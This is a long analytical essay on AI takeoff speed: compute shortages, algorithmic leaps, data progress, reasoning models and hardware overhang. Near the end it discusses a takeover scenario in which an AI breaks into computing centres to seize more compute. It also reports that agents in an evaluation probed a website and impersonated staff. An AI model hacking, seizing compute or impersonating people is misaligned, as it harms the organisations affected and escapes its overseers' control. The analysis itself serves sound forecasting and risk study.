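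Dividing the second equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast, so λ × (growth of E) must equal β × (growth of A). Hence:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

If F is a power law, a 1% rise in effective compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, γ. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into:

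**growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute**

The paper gives values of about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, which make the multiplier 0.89. If research compute quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did until 2025. If compute only doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is half as high, so the horizon takes about fourteen months to double.

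The model's results depend on the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, because extra AI researchers would be useless without extra chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little: halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. But in that version, staff numbers grow only 1.6-fold a year, and the number of AI researchers could grow much faster.

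To test whether F is a power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose with compute roughly as a power law over about four orders of magnitude, though the largest models did slightly worse than the power law predicted. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive evidence.

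The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute are diminishing, and there are some signs of this in the largest models, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

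The compute slowdown hadn't reached the leading laboratories by late 2026. Epoch AI found that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, faster than the 2.2-fold growth that its lead-time estimate started from. But the time horizon grew much faster than the model implies. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. With a multiplier of 0.89, research compute would have had to grow almost fourteenfold a year to produce that.

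The close link between the growth of compute and the growth of the time horizon did not hold in 2026. Algorithms may have improved faster than one would predict from experimental compute alone, perhaps because AI was helping with the research. Each increase in effective compute may also have started to produce more capability than before. METR's newer tasks are different and harder, so the comparison with the old trend is less exact.

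METR found time horizons of up to 27 hours. If they kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 167 hours, or one working month, in about September 2027. A compute slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone, though it could still delay harder ones.

### How compute can still arrive suddenly

The world's stock of chips grows gradually, but the capacity of the largest data centre grows in jumps. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same peak computing power. By this measure, the capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3-fold a year since August 2024. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected the Colossus 2 data centre to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents in July, with no site meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027. It projected that a Google site would reach 2 million in October 2027 and that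 another site, in Cedar Rapids, would reach 3.5 million six weeks later.

The record would thus more than triple in six weeks after fifteen months without a change. That is a large step for a company that wants to train one model at one site, but it isn't a jump by AI Impacts' measure, because steady growth from July 2026 would have reached 3.5 million H100 equivalents in slightly less than a year, about five months before Cedar Rapids does. Satellite images and permits also let outsiders learn about the site in advance. If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, even 3.5 million would be only about 3% of the total in late 2027, too little to affect worldwide deployment much.

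Moving existing chips is quicker than adding new ones, and harder for outsiders to see. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips for customers, 30% for experiments and 10% for training. If it moved half of the customers' chips to training, training compute would quadruple overnight, which is a year's growth for a laboratory that normally quadruples its compute every year. Moving the same chips to experiments would only double experimental compute, because experiments start with a larger share. Training compute could rise at most tenfold, if training took every chip.

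Laboratories already make such choices on a smaller scale. In *The Compute Crunch*, saanyaojha writes that OpenAI shelved Sora, its video generator, partly to free up compute. In 2026, Anthropic rented a whole data centre from SpaceX, the first Colossus site, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, for $1.25 billion a month. Constantin (2026) reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its others. Anthropic probably had a million or more H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so this contract may have increased its compute by up to 30%.

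A laboratory can't keep taking chips away from customers for long unless investors cover the lost income. Dina (2026) stresses in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic needs customer revenue to pay for its compute. Some chips also lack the connections needed for a large training run, and the run takes time. A laboratory is therefore unlikely to move the chips permanently, but it might accept these obstacles for a while if it believed a breakthrough was a few months away.

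A laboratory's own use of AI can also surge while its public products improve gradually. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. If such use started at 1% of a laboratory's compute and kept doubling monthly, it would reach 64% in six months. Growth would then soon have to slow, but customers might have noticed only tighter usage limits. Scarce compute makes such a hidden surge more likely if the laboratory expects its own research to be worth more than the income from renting out its best model.

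### Which shortage smooths which curve

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a shortage of experimental compute seems to smooth the frontier more than a shortage of training compute does. Doubling training compute doubles effective compute as soon as the new run is finished, while doubling experimental compute only makes algorithms improve faster. With λ ÷ β at 0.95, the algorithms end up almost twice as efficient, with much of the gain coming over several months. Even a sudden move of chips into experiments therefore produces a gradual gain, at least if discoveries come in a steady stream.

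A shortage of compute for running AI models mainly affects deployment. Once a model is trained, each extra chip allows a little more work, so the amount of AI work grows roughly in step with chip supply and efficiency. The shortage limits frontier progress only when AI systems do much of the research.

| What is scarce | Effect on frontier capability | Effect on deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Limits the size of models, but allows steps when a site opens or a laboratory moves chips | Weak once a model exists, because copying its weights is easy |
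| Experimental compute | Smooths it most, unless better researchers or AI can make up for fewer experiments | Indirect, through slower improvements in models and running costs |
| Running compute | Weak while humans do the research, stronger as AI takes it over | Smooths it strongly, though a laboratory may still move quickly inside its own walls |

In late 2026 the market was easing for small groups of chips, which are useful mostly for running models and smaller experiments, while some large connected clusters were becoming more expensive. If that continues, compute constraints on deployment will start to loosen before those on large training runs.

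## How large and how sudden algorithmic advances have been

The last premise to test in the argument that scarce compute smooths a takeoff is that the compute needed for a given capability doesn't fall suddenly. This premise is the hardest to check. Outsiders can see a data centre being built in satellite images, but a laboratory can keep a better training method secret, and the effect of even a published method is hard to quantify.

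### Measuring training efficiency

There are two main ways to measure algorithmic efficiency in training. Neither separates better algorithms from better data.

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to fix a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measure how fast the compute needed fell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, does this at many levels of a benchmark index in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. A subjectively weighted average of the results is about 60× a year, which means the compute needed for a fixed score halves about every two months, but the median result is only 16× a year.

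Each of these trend lines may rest on a handful of models, so the timing of releases can badly distort it. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that would cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

The alternative is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that:

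C = k × ln F + b

C is the capability score, F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with less compute, and the saving is:

**yearly efficiency gain = e^(Δb ÷ k)**

The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Llama, since models in one generation share the same algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Software quality at the frontier rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a gain of about 6× a year. But k sits in an exponent, so small errors in it change the result a lot. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and an estimate of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20×. A lower k leads to a higher estimate because, if compute adds less capability, more of the progress must have come from software.

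In 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI collected the available estimates. His sources include a 2024 paper he wrote with colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023, and Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons. He also found a few figures for post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a useful assistant. These come from a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy, and Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*.

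| Estimate | Covers | Efficiency gain | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 3× a year | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 3× a year | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), main method | Mostly pre-training | 6× a year | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| The same paper, alternative regression | Mostly pre-training | 20× a year | 7× to 40× (95%) |
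| The same paper, direct observation | Mostly pre-training | 10× a year | 2× to 400× (range of estimates) |
| MIRI | Mostly pre-training | 16× a year (median); 20× (overall guess) | 2× to 200× (80%, for the guess) |
| Davidson and colleagues (2023) | Post-training | Usually 5× to 30× per innovation | – |
| Anthropic | Post-training | 3× a year, informal | – |
| Epoch AI on reasoning models | Post-training | About 10×, once | – |
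| Ho's own best guess (2026) | All training | 10× a year | 2× to 50× (80%) |

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability, but it doesn't produce a model more capable than the teacher. Estimates of catch-up progress can therefore be far higher than the rate at which software advances the frontier, and the usual accounting inflates them further by leaving out the compute used to train the teacher.

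The statistical models also have problems. The 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Developers also tune their AI models to do well on benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

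Still, several flawed methods all suggest that algorithmic efficiency grows severalfold each year. A simpler comparison implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on a test of general knowledge. Models have also become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 5× to 10× a year, partly because of better hardware and competition.

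An algorithmic leap is an advance worth more than one year of the earlier trend, so uncertainty about the trend affects which advances count as leaps. If the trend is 3× a year, any advance above 3× counts, but very few do if it is 10× a year.

### A few large advances or many small ones

If training had become 10× more efficient each year, it would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. But the two models have broadly similar designs, and there is no known list of inventions whose combined effect obviously accounts for a gain that large.

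Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that frontier companies often find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes 2×, and occasionally 10×. If their effects multiply, it would take thirteen 1.2× gains to match one 10× gain.

In practice, the gains from separate algorithmic improvements don't quite multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran ablations on a small modern language model. They replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most replacements raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2, and changing the learning-rate schedule made almost no difference. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern model would be 21.7 times as efficient as its pre-2017 predecessor, but the measured figure was 7.9. Two changes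 that each make training more stable, for instance, may help little more together than either does alone.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives another reason to doubt that small steps compound forever. Many of these steps optimise for one set-up, such as a type of chip or size of model. Set-ups keep changing, so there is always more of this work to do, but the gains from each round are limited.

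So small steps seemed to explain only a small part of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for about a 60-fold gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested.

They then tested whether the missing gains appear only at larger scale by training two kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. One was the Transformer, which appeared in 2017 and is the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was the LSTM, the leading design before it, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 FLOP of training compute, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that compute (3 × 10^16 FLOP).

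Most other changes had about the same effect at every size. A Transformer with several components from 2017 lagged behind a modern one by a roughly constant factor, and the effect of choosing between two common optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's weights) was also roughly constant.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one more gain that grows with scale, which came from a better rule for dividing a training budget between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that gave too little to text, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 with the Chinchilla rule. The two rules give similar results for some smaller budgets, but the old one wastes more and more compute as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain instead of measuring it, and they assumed that developers had followed the old rule.

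The paper's totals for the frontier come from extending these lines far beyond its experiments. Different totals are in circulation because the paper has two versions. Epoch AI quotes a gain of more than 20,000×, while the revised version gives 3,360×.

| Version of the paper | Frontier training compute | LSTM to Transformer (old budget rule) | Chinchilla rule | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
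| Original | 2025, about 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 846× | Nearly 10× | 2.6× | 21,400× |
| Original | 2023, about 10^22 FLOP | 725× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 6,930× |
| Revised | 2023, about 10^22 FLOP | 352× | 3.7× | 2.6× | 3,360× |

About half of the discrepancy arises because the figures are for different years. The larger figure is for 2025 compute and the smaller one for 2023 compute, and going back two years divides the original total by three. The rest comes from a new estimate of how fast the Transformer's advantage grows. In the revised experiments, that advantage was 7.9× and 29× at two levels of performance, compared with 6.3× and 26× in the original. The advantage therefore grows slightly more slowly between the two levels, which halves the total when extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

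Neither total is very reliable. Both are extrapolated to an LSTM trained with at least 10^22 FLOP, which nobody would build, from experiments that stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, or 10^17 for LSTMs. Researchers have also spent far more time learning to tune Transformers at scale than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The concentration of the gains is a more robust finding. In both versions, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for about nine-tenths of the total, measured in logarithms.

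Scale-dependent ideas may account for an even larger share of the gains. Over half of "everything else" is a doubling from the mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only part of the model. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies in which this gain also grows with compute, though they differ widely on its size. One puts it at 7× with 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× with only 10^20.

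### Why a sudden idea can have a gradual effect

Suppose a model's avoidable error falls as a power of training compute C. With the old method the error is p × C^(−α), and with the new one it is q × C^(−β). The efficiency gain f is the factor by which the new method can cut compute and still match the old one:

p × C^(−α) = q × (C ÷ f)^(−β)

Solving for f gives:

**f = (p ÷ q)^(1 ÷ β) × C^(1 − α ÷ β)**

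If the two exponents are equal, C drops out and the new method is worth the same factor at every scale. Such a gain is scale-invariant. If β is larger than α, the gain grows with compute, and it forms a rising straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The plot shows an invented example of each, with a slope of one third for the rising line:

```
 gain
1,000 |                                           D
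  300 |                                    D
  100 |                             D
   30 |                      D
   10 |               D
    3 | I------X------I------I------I------I------I
    1 | D
      +---------------------------------------------
       10^15         10^18         10^21         10^24
            training compute (FLOP, log scale)

 I = scale-invariant idea    D = scale-dependent idea
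 X = the two lines cross
```

A researcher who tested both ideas with 10^15 FLOP would keep the scale-invariant one, which triples efficiency, and might well discard the other, even though it would improve efficiency a thousandfold at 10^24 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues use 4.2× a year as the growth rate of frontier training compute. At that rate, with a slope of one third, the gain from a scale-dependent idea grows by about 60% a year. An idea worth 3× when it is published will be worth about 33× five years later. The remaining factor of eleven comes from added compute, so it arrives only as fast as developers can buy chips.

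A smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency could therefore reflect a steady stream of inventions or, equally, one old invention whose benefit grows with compute. In the second case, the trend is smooth because chip supply grows smoothly. Forethought reports that the original version of the paper implies a gain of only 155× between 2017 and 2025 at a constant 10^18 FLOP, against 21,400× with the compute that developers actually had. Most of the 155× still comes from the Transformer.

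A leap is also hard to define because the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The models' efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers, assuming mixture-of-experts gives a constant twofold gain. It makes sense to compare a leap with the best method in use just before it, at the largest training scale of the time.

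Scale dependence can also make progress less smooth. If everyone misses the idea in the example for five years, its discovery brings a single 33× gain, equal to more than three years of progress at 3× a year. Forethought thinks such an oversight is unlikely to last, because a large gain is hard to miss. For example, if nobody had thought of the Transformer until 2026, a good implementation would have been a thousand times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a very bad one might have been a hundred times as efficient. That hundredfold gain would still have been an enormous leap. The faster compute grows, the more a few years' delay in finding such an idea adds to the eventual jump.

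### The case for better data

The rival explanation, which Beren Millidge argues for in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, is that most "algorithmic progress" is better data. Millidge objects that forecasters use the term for whatever progress is left after they account for compute. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but they now filter and rewrite text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and choose it to suit the tasks they care about. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were spending billions of dollars on data.

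*Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports an experiment that paired a published model recipe and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025 in different combinations, trained models from scratch, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text helped as much as using 12× more compute, while six years of better recipes helped only as much as using 3.7× more. Here too, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Using both gave a measured improvement of about 1.57× a year, or 15× over six years, rather than 44×.

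The experiment contradicts Gundlach and colleagues less directly than it seems to. Its oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so it misses the largest leap on their list, the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from better data. Both results would make sense if the Transformer provided the big gain in 2017 and better data provided much of the improvement after 2019.

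It is unclear how far the data result applies to frontier models. A small model has little capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower quality. Some of the newer components are also meant to keep very large training runs from failing, and a run of 10^19 FLOP is too small to need them. On the other hand, Ho observes that capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than old ideas working better at larger scale.

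If data is the main source of progress, single leaps are probably rarer, since developers improve their training text piece by piece, by filtering, buying and generating it. Progress could still be uneven. In the experiment, the Pile did much worse than the Reddit-linked web pages from 2019, even though it is newer and more varied. Several small gains can also reach users together in one release, because better text improves a model only when a developer trains on it.

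### Reasoning models as a test case

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, is the best recent candidate for a leap. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train it to work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. It fitted a curve linking compute to test scores for earlier GPT models and read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. The estimate was about 9× on a set of difficult science questions. Across several science and mathematics tests and two companies' models, the central estimate was about 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×.

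The table converts this and the other main advances into years of progress, using log(gain) ÷ log(yearly trend).

| Advance | Gain | Years of progress at 3× a year | Years of progress at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, at the compute of 2017 | 77× | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Reasoning models | 10× | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Chinchilla rule, at the compute of 2023 | 3.7× | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 2× | 0.6 | 0.3 |
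| Other tested changes since 2017, combined | 1.3× | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The Transformer was a leap whether the earlier trend is taken to be 3× or 10× a year. Other estimates of its gain at that scale range from 20× to 91×, and even 20× would be enough. Reasoning models clearly count as a leap if the earlier trend was 3× a year, which is the central estimate for 2012 to 2023 and so the natural choice. At 10× a year, they are borderline.

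Part of the 10× gain comes from reasoning models writing much more before they answer, which doesn't save compute. Comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to the training and half to the longer thinking. On a logarithmic scale, that leaves a little over 3× for training, which is barely a leap even on the slower trend. Extended thinking also made Claude produce 10 to 20 times as many tokens. The best models improved, but the same chips could answer far fewer questions at the new standard, so in the short run the advance made compute scarcer for deployment.

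The jump was also fairly modest at the frontier. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the best notable model of June 2024 scored 1.81, and o1 scored 2.28 that December. The frontier had been rising by 0.35 a year, so this was 1.3 years of progress in half a year, a jump of about ten months by AI Impacts' formula. This jump is smaller than the one in efficiency because developers were also adding compute, and fast compute growth can make an algorithmic leap less visible at the frontier. If software improves 3× a year and training compute grows 4×, effective compute grows 12× a year, and a tenfold algorithmic advance puts the frontier only eleven months ahead of trend.

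The larger effect was on the speed of progress afterwards. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Over two years, the faster rate adds 16 more points than the slower one, a gain that would take 2.7 years at the slower rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern on three of four measures, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

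One idea may not explain all of this, because the dates don't fit perfectly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the change of pace in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, although METR's time horizons sped up in October. The method for finding such breaks is also crude. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time when there wasn't one. Developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more compute to run their models in the same few months. The three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reward the right ones automatically. Reasoning barely helped on some tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken.

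Reasoning models probably brought a leap in efficiency on tasks with checkable answers and a change in the rate of progress at the frontier as a whole. We would expect that change in rate if the benefit of reasoning training depends on scale, but there is little evidence that it does. Forethought notes that a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can be rewarded for succeeding, and that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Ho thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2. Nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute.

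### Whether large advances need large experiments

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) sorts algorithmic advances by whether they help small models. Compute-independent advances do, while compute-dependent ones help only large models and may do little for small models or even harm them. If the best ideas are compute-dependent, only laboratories with a lot of compute can find them.

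Josephson's team tested several advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three compute-independent advances (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of about 3.5×. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, gave no gain in training. Models were too small for memory to matter much when Google researchers introduced the technique in 2019, but it later became important for large models. Josephson classes both multi-query attention and the Transformer as compute-dependent, puts the Transformer's gain at 10× to 50× at large scale, and attributes perhaps 99% of historical gains to compute-dependent advances.

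The Transformer doesn't fit that category well. Gundlach and colleagues measured a sixfold advantage over the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, which a single V100 chip from 2017 can perform in eight seconds at its peak rate. The advantage grew with scale, but it already showed up in a very small experiment. Researchers can therefore find an idea with very little compute even if it needs a great deal to deliver its full benefit. Josephson's 99% doesn't separate these two requirements, so it overstates how far a shortage of compute would hold back discovery.

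Tom Davidson also objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. As frontier runs have grown, laboratories have been able to run fewer of them, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Josephson replies that experiments now considered small are larger than they used to be. A test on a few hundred H100s is small for a leading laboratory, but most independent researchers couldn't run it, and it may be large enough to reveal a compute-dependent gain.

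DeepSeek-V3 fits either view. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on more powerful chips, so a company with restricted access to hardware could still find and use major efficiency gains. But Josephson points out that DeepSeek-V3's most valuable techniques work best at scale, and 2.8 million GPU-hours is still a lot of compute.

Small tests can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Laboratories therefore have a reason to test a promising idea at several scales before using it in a frontier training run. Those tests give the laboratory some warning of a leap, but outsiders may see no sign of it until the finished model is released.

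## Hardware overhang

A laboratory that finds a much better algorithm can use it only on the chips it can get. If those chips can run only a few hundred copies of the new AI, little changes outside the laboratory at first, but a hundred million copies could change a great deal within weeks.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. As soon as one such system exists, a large number probably do. In the opposite case, the software arrives before the hardware to run it is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

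People also use "overhang" when an existing model may be able to do far more than anyone uses it for, because nobody has connected it to the right data or redesigned a job around it. This differs from a hardware overhang because users can close the gap without new software from the laboratory. A hardware overhang can form while a government bans AI development, but it can also form without a ban. Chips already in use, such as those running video recommendations, are part of the overhang if their owners could quickly switch them to the new AI. Chips sitting in a warehouse don't count if there is no electricity to run them.

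### Counting the copies

The size of an overhang follows from a simple division:

**copies that can run = compute that can be redirected ÷ compute per copy**

*Counting AGIs* uses this formula to work through Tom Davidson's estimate of how many copies of GPT-4 could run on the chips that trained it. Training took about 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP a second. One token takes about two FLOP per weight, and Davidson inferred that GPT-4 had about 500 billion weights, so each token takes about 10^12 FLOP. The chips could therefore produce about 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies if each works at ten tokens a second.

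Larger training runs use enough chips to run more copies of the finished model. Suppose the next model has ten times as many weights and learns from ten times as much text. Training it in the same time takes a hundred times as many chips, but each copy needs only ten times as much compute to run, so the training chips can run ten times as many copies, or 3 million. In a more extreme example, Davidson supposed that training human-level AI takes 10^36 FLOP, a tenth of all the compute available that year. Another tenth could then run about 3 trillion copies, if each needs 10^16 FLOP a second. The overhang would be largest for AI that takes a great deal of compute to train but fairly little to run.

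Real chips fall short of such calculations. Epoch AI first calculated that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips could produce 640,000 tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, a large open model, but lowered the figure to 400,000 after calibrating it against real tests. The compute a developer can redirect is also much less than the world's total. *Counting AGIs* points out that rival companies will want their own chips, and that a government project would probably avoid using anyone else's for security reasons.

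A more recent estimate, *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), covers the whole industry. It uses forecasts of memory shipments from 2025 to 2027 to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplies that by the number of AI agents each chip can run. With the most capable models, those agents could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent running nonstop does 4.2 forty-hour weeks of work each week, so this equals about 33 to 167 million agents running at once. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion.

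By those figures, if an algorithmic leap made it possible to run a model of the best quality at DeepSeek's cost, the same hardware could support 11 to 57 times as many top-quality agents. However, Li and Bye's totals assume that every chip runs agents, and delays in building data centres could keep some chips out of use.

Efficiency gains can also be expressed in years of hardware growth. If the stock of hardware grows G-fold a year, then after t years it can run G^t times as many copies. A k-fold cut in the compute each copy needs has the same effect at once. Setting G^t equal to k gives:

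**years of hardware growth delivered at once = ln k ÷ ln G**

| Yearly growth of hardware | 3-fold cut | 10-fold cut | 100-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 years | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |
| 2.6-fold | 1.1 years | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 3-fold | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 4.6-fold | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |

Which row applies depends on what one measures. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that computing power grew only 2.6-fold in the latest year, while the capacity to run agents, which also depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold. At that 4.6-fold rate, a tenfold cut in an agent's hardware needs would equal about a year and a half of growth, assuming the cut applies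 to memory too.

### Overhang in the middle of a shortage

A hardware overhang can exist even during a chip shortage, because it depends on what the existing chips could run with better software, not on whether there are enough of them to meet demand for running today's software.

Suppose a laboratory has a million chips, each running ten copies of an agent, and customers want 100 million copies at cost. Every chip is busy, and nine-tenths of the demand goes unmet. Then an engineer finds a way to run the agent with a tenth of the compute. The laboratory can now run 100 million copies on the same chips, which ends the shortage, at least until lower prices attract more customers.

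If the engineer had found the method two years later, after the stock of chips had grown 2.6-fold a year, the laboratory could have gone from 68 million copies to 676 million. The leap would still be worth 2.4 years of hardware growth, but it would add almost seven times as many copies. A hardware shortage encourages investors to pay for those extra chips, which can enlarge the overhang for a later leap.

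The stock of AI chips was already large in 2026. Exponential View, a technology newsletter, estimated that AI providers worldwide processed about 5 billion tokens a second. Epoch AI calculated that the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI compute, could have processed all of those tokens with Kimi K2.6 if the requests were not too long. Yet companies were rationing access to AI that spring, and in November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as exceeding supply. Chips also have to train models, serve larger ones and handle the long inputs that agents need.

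A shortage of compute does shrink an overhang in one respect. Epoch AI expects companies that are short of compute to work harder on serving models efficiently. If they find most of the available savings one at a time, fewer remain to be discovered suddenly.

### When an overhang leads to a jump

An overhang by itself doesn't make progress jump. Deployment is likely to jump only if the software advance meets several conditions.

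The advance has to be sudden. Ten improvements of 26% each also cut compute needs tenfold, but if developers find them over two years, the number of copies rises a little every few months.

Powerful AI also has to work on chips that people already own. If it needs a new kind of chip, the number of copies can grow only as fast as factories make those chips.

A new training method can cause a sudden jump in capability only if retraining is quick and affordable, since the method has no effect until the training run ends. If the run needs more chips than anyone has, the jump can't happen until more are made.

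Finally, an extra copy has to be worth running. Few people would want ten times as many AI bookkeepers if each one got a third of the accounts wrong. The same efficiency gain matters far more if the AI is already reliable enough to work without constant checking, or if the algorithmic leap itself makes it that reliable.

The opening comment in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* proposed that AI capabilities would jump once an AI was likely to succeed at breaking into a computing centre, expanding into it, and using its greater capability to break into better-defended ones. The commenter did not think a hardware overhang would be enough to cause a jump, because a slightly weaker AI would have arrived slightly earlier and could have used the spare hardware first.

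Another participant replied that if the slightly weaker AI came before the conceptual breakthrough, its software would be too inefficient to exploit the hardware. If it came after, it would already have the sudden advantage that the overhang argument predicts. On this view, the breakthrough causes the jump, and the AI doesn't have to cross any special threshold.

The reply is right if the breakthrough arrives all at once, as the Transformer might have if nobody had thought of it until 2026. The objection is stronger if the first version of an idea gives a 20% gain and researchers need two years to get the rest, because the weaker versions use up the overhang gradually.

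The two sides were also describing different parts of the division of available compute by compute per copy. A more efficient algorithm lowers the compute each copy needs, while successful hacking raises the compute an AI can get. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. An AI that started with that share could increase it by a factor of seven to ten at most, and only if it captured every other chip and nobody switched them off. Some of the necessary behaviour has already appeared on a small scale. Epoch AI reported that AI agents in an outside evaluation probed its website and impersonated its staff in October 2026, though they reached no private data. Taking over a data centre and keeping control of it would be much harder.

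A jump can therefore happen with or without a threshold, but its size differs:

| | Compute per copy falls gradually | Compute per copy suddenly falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
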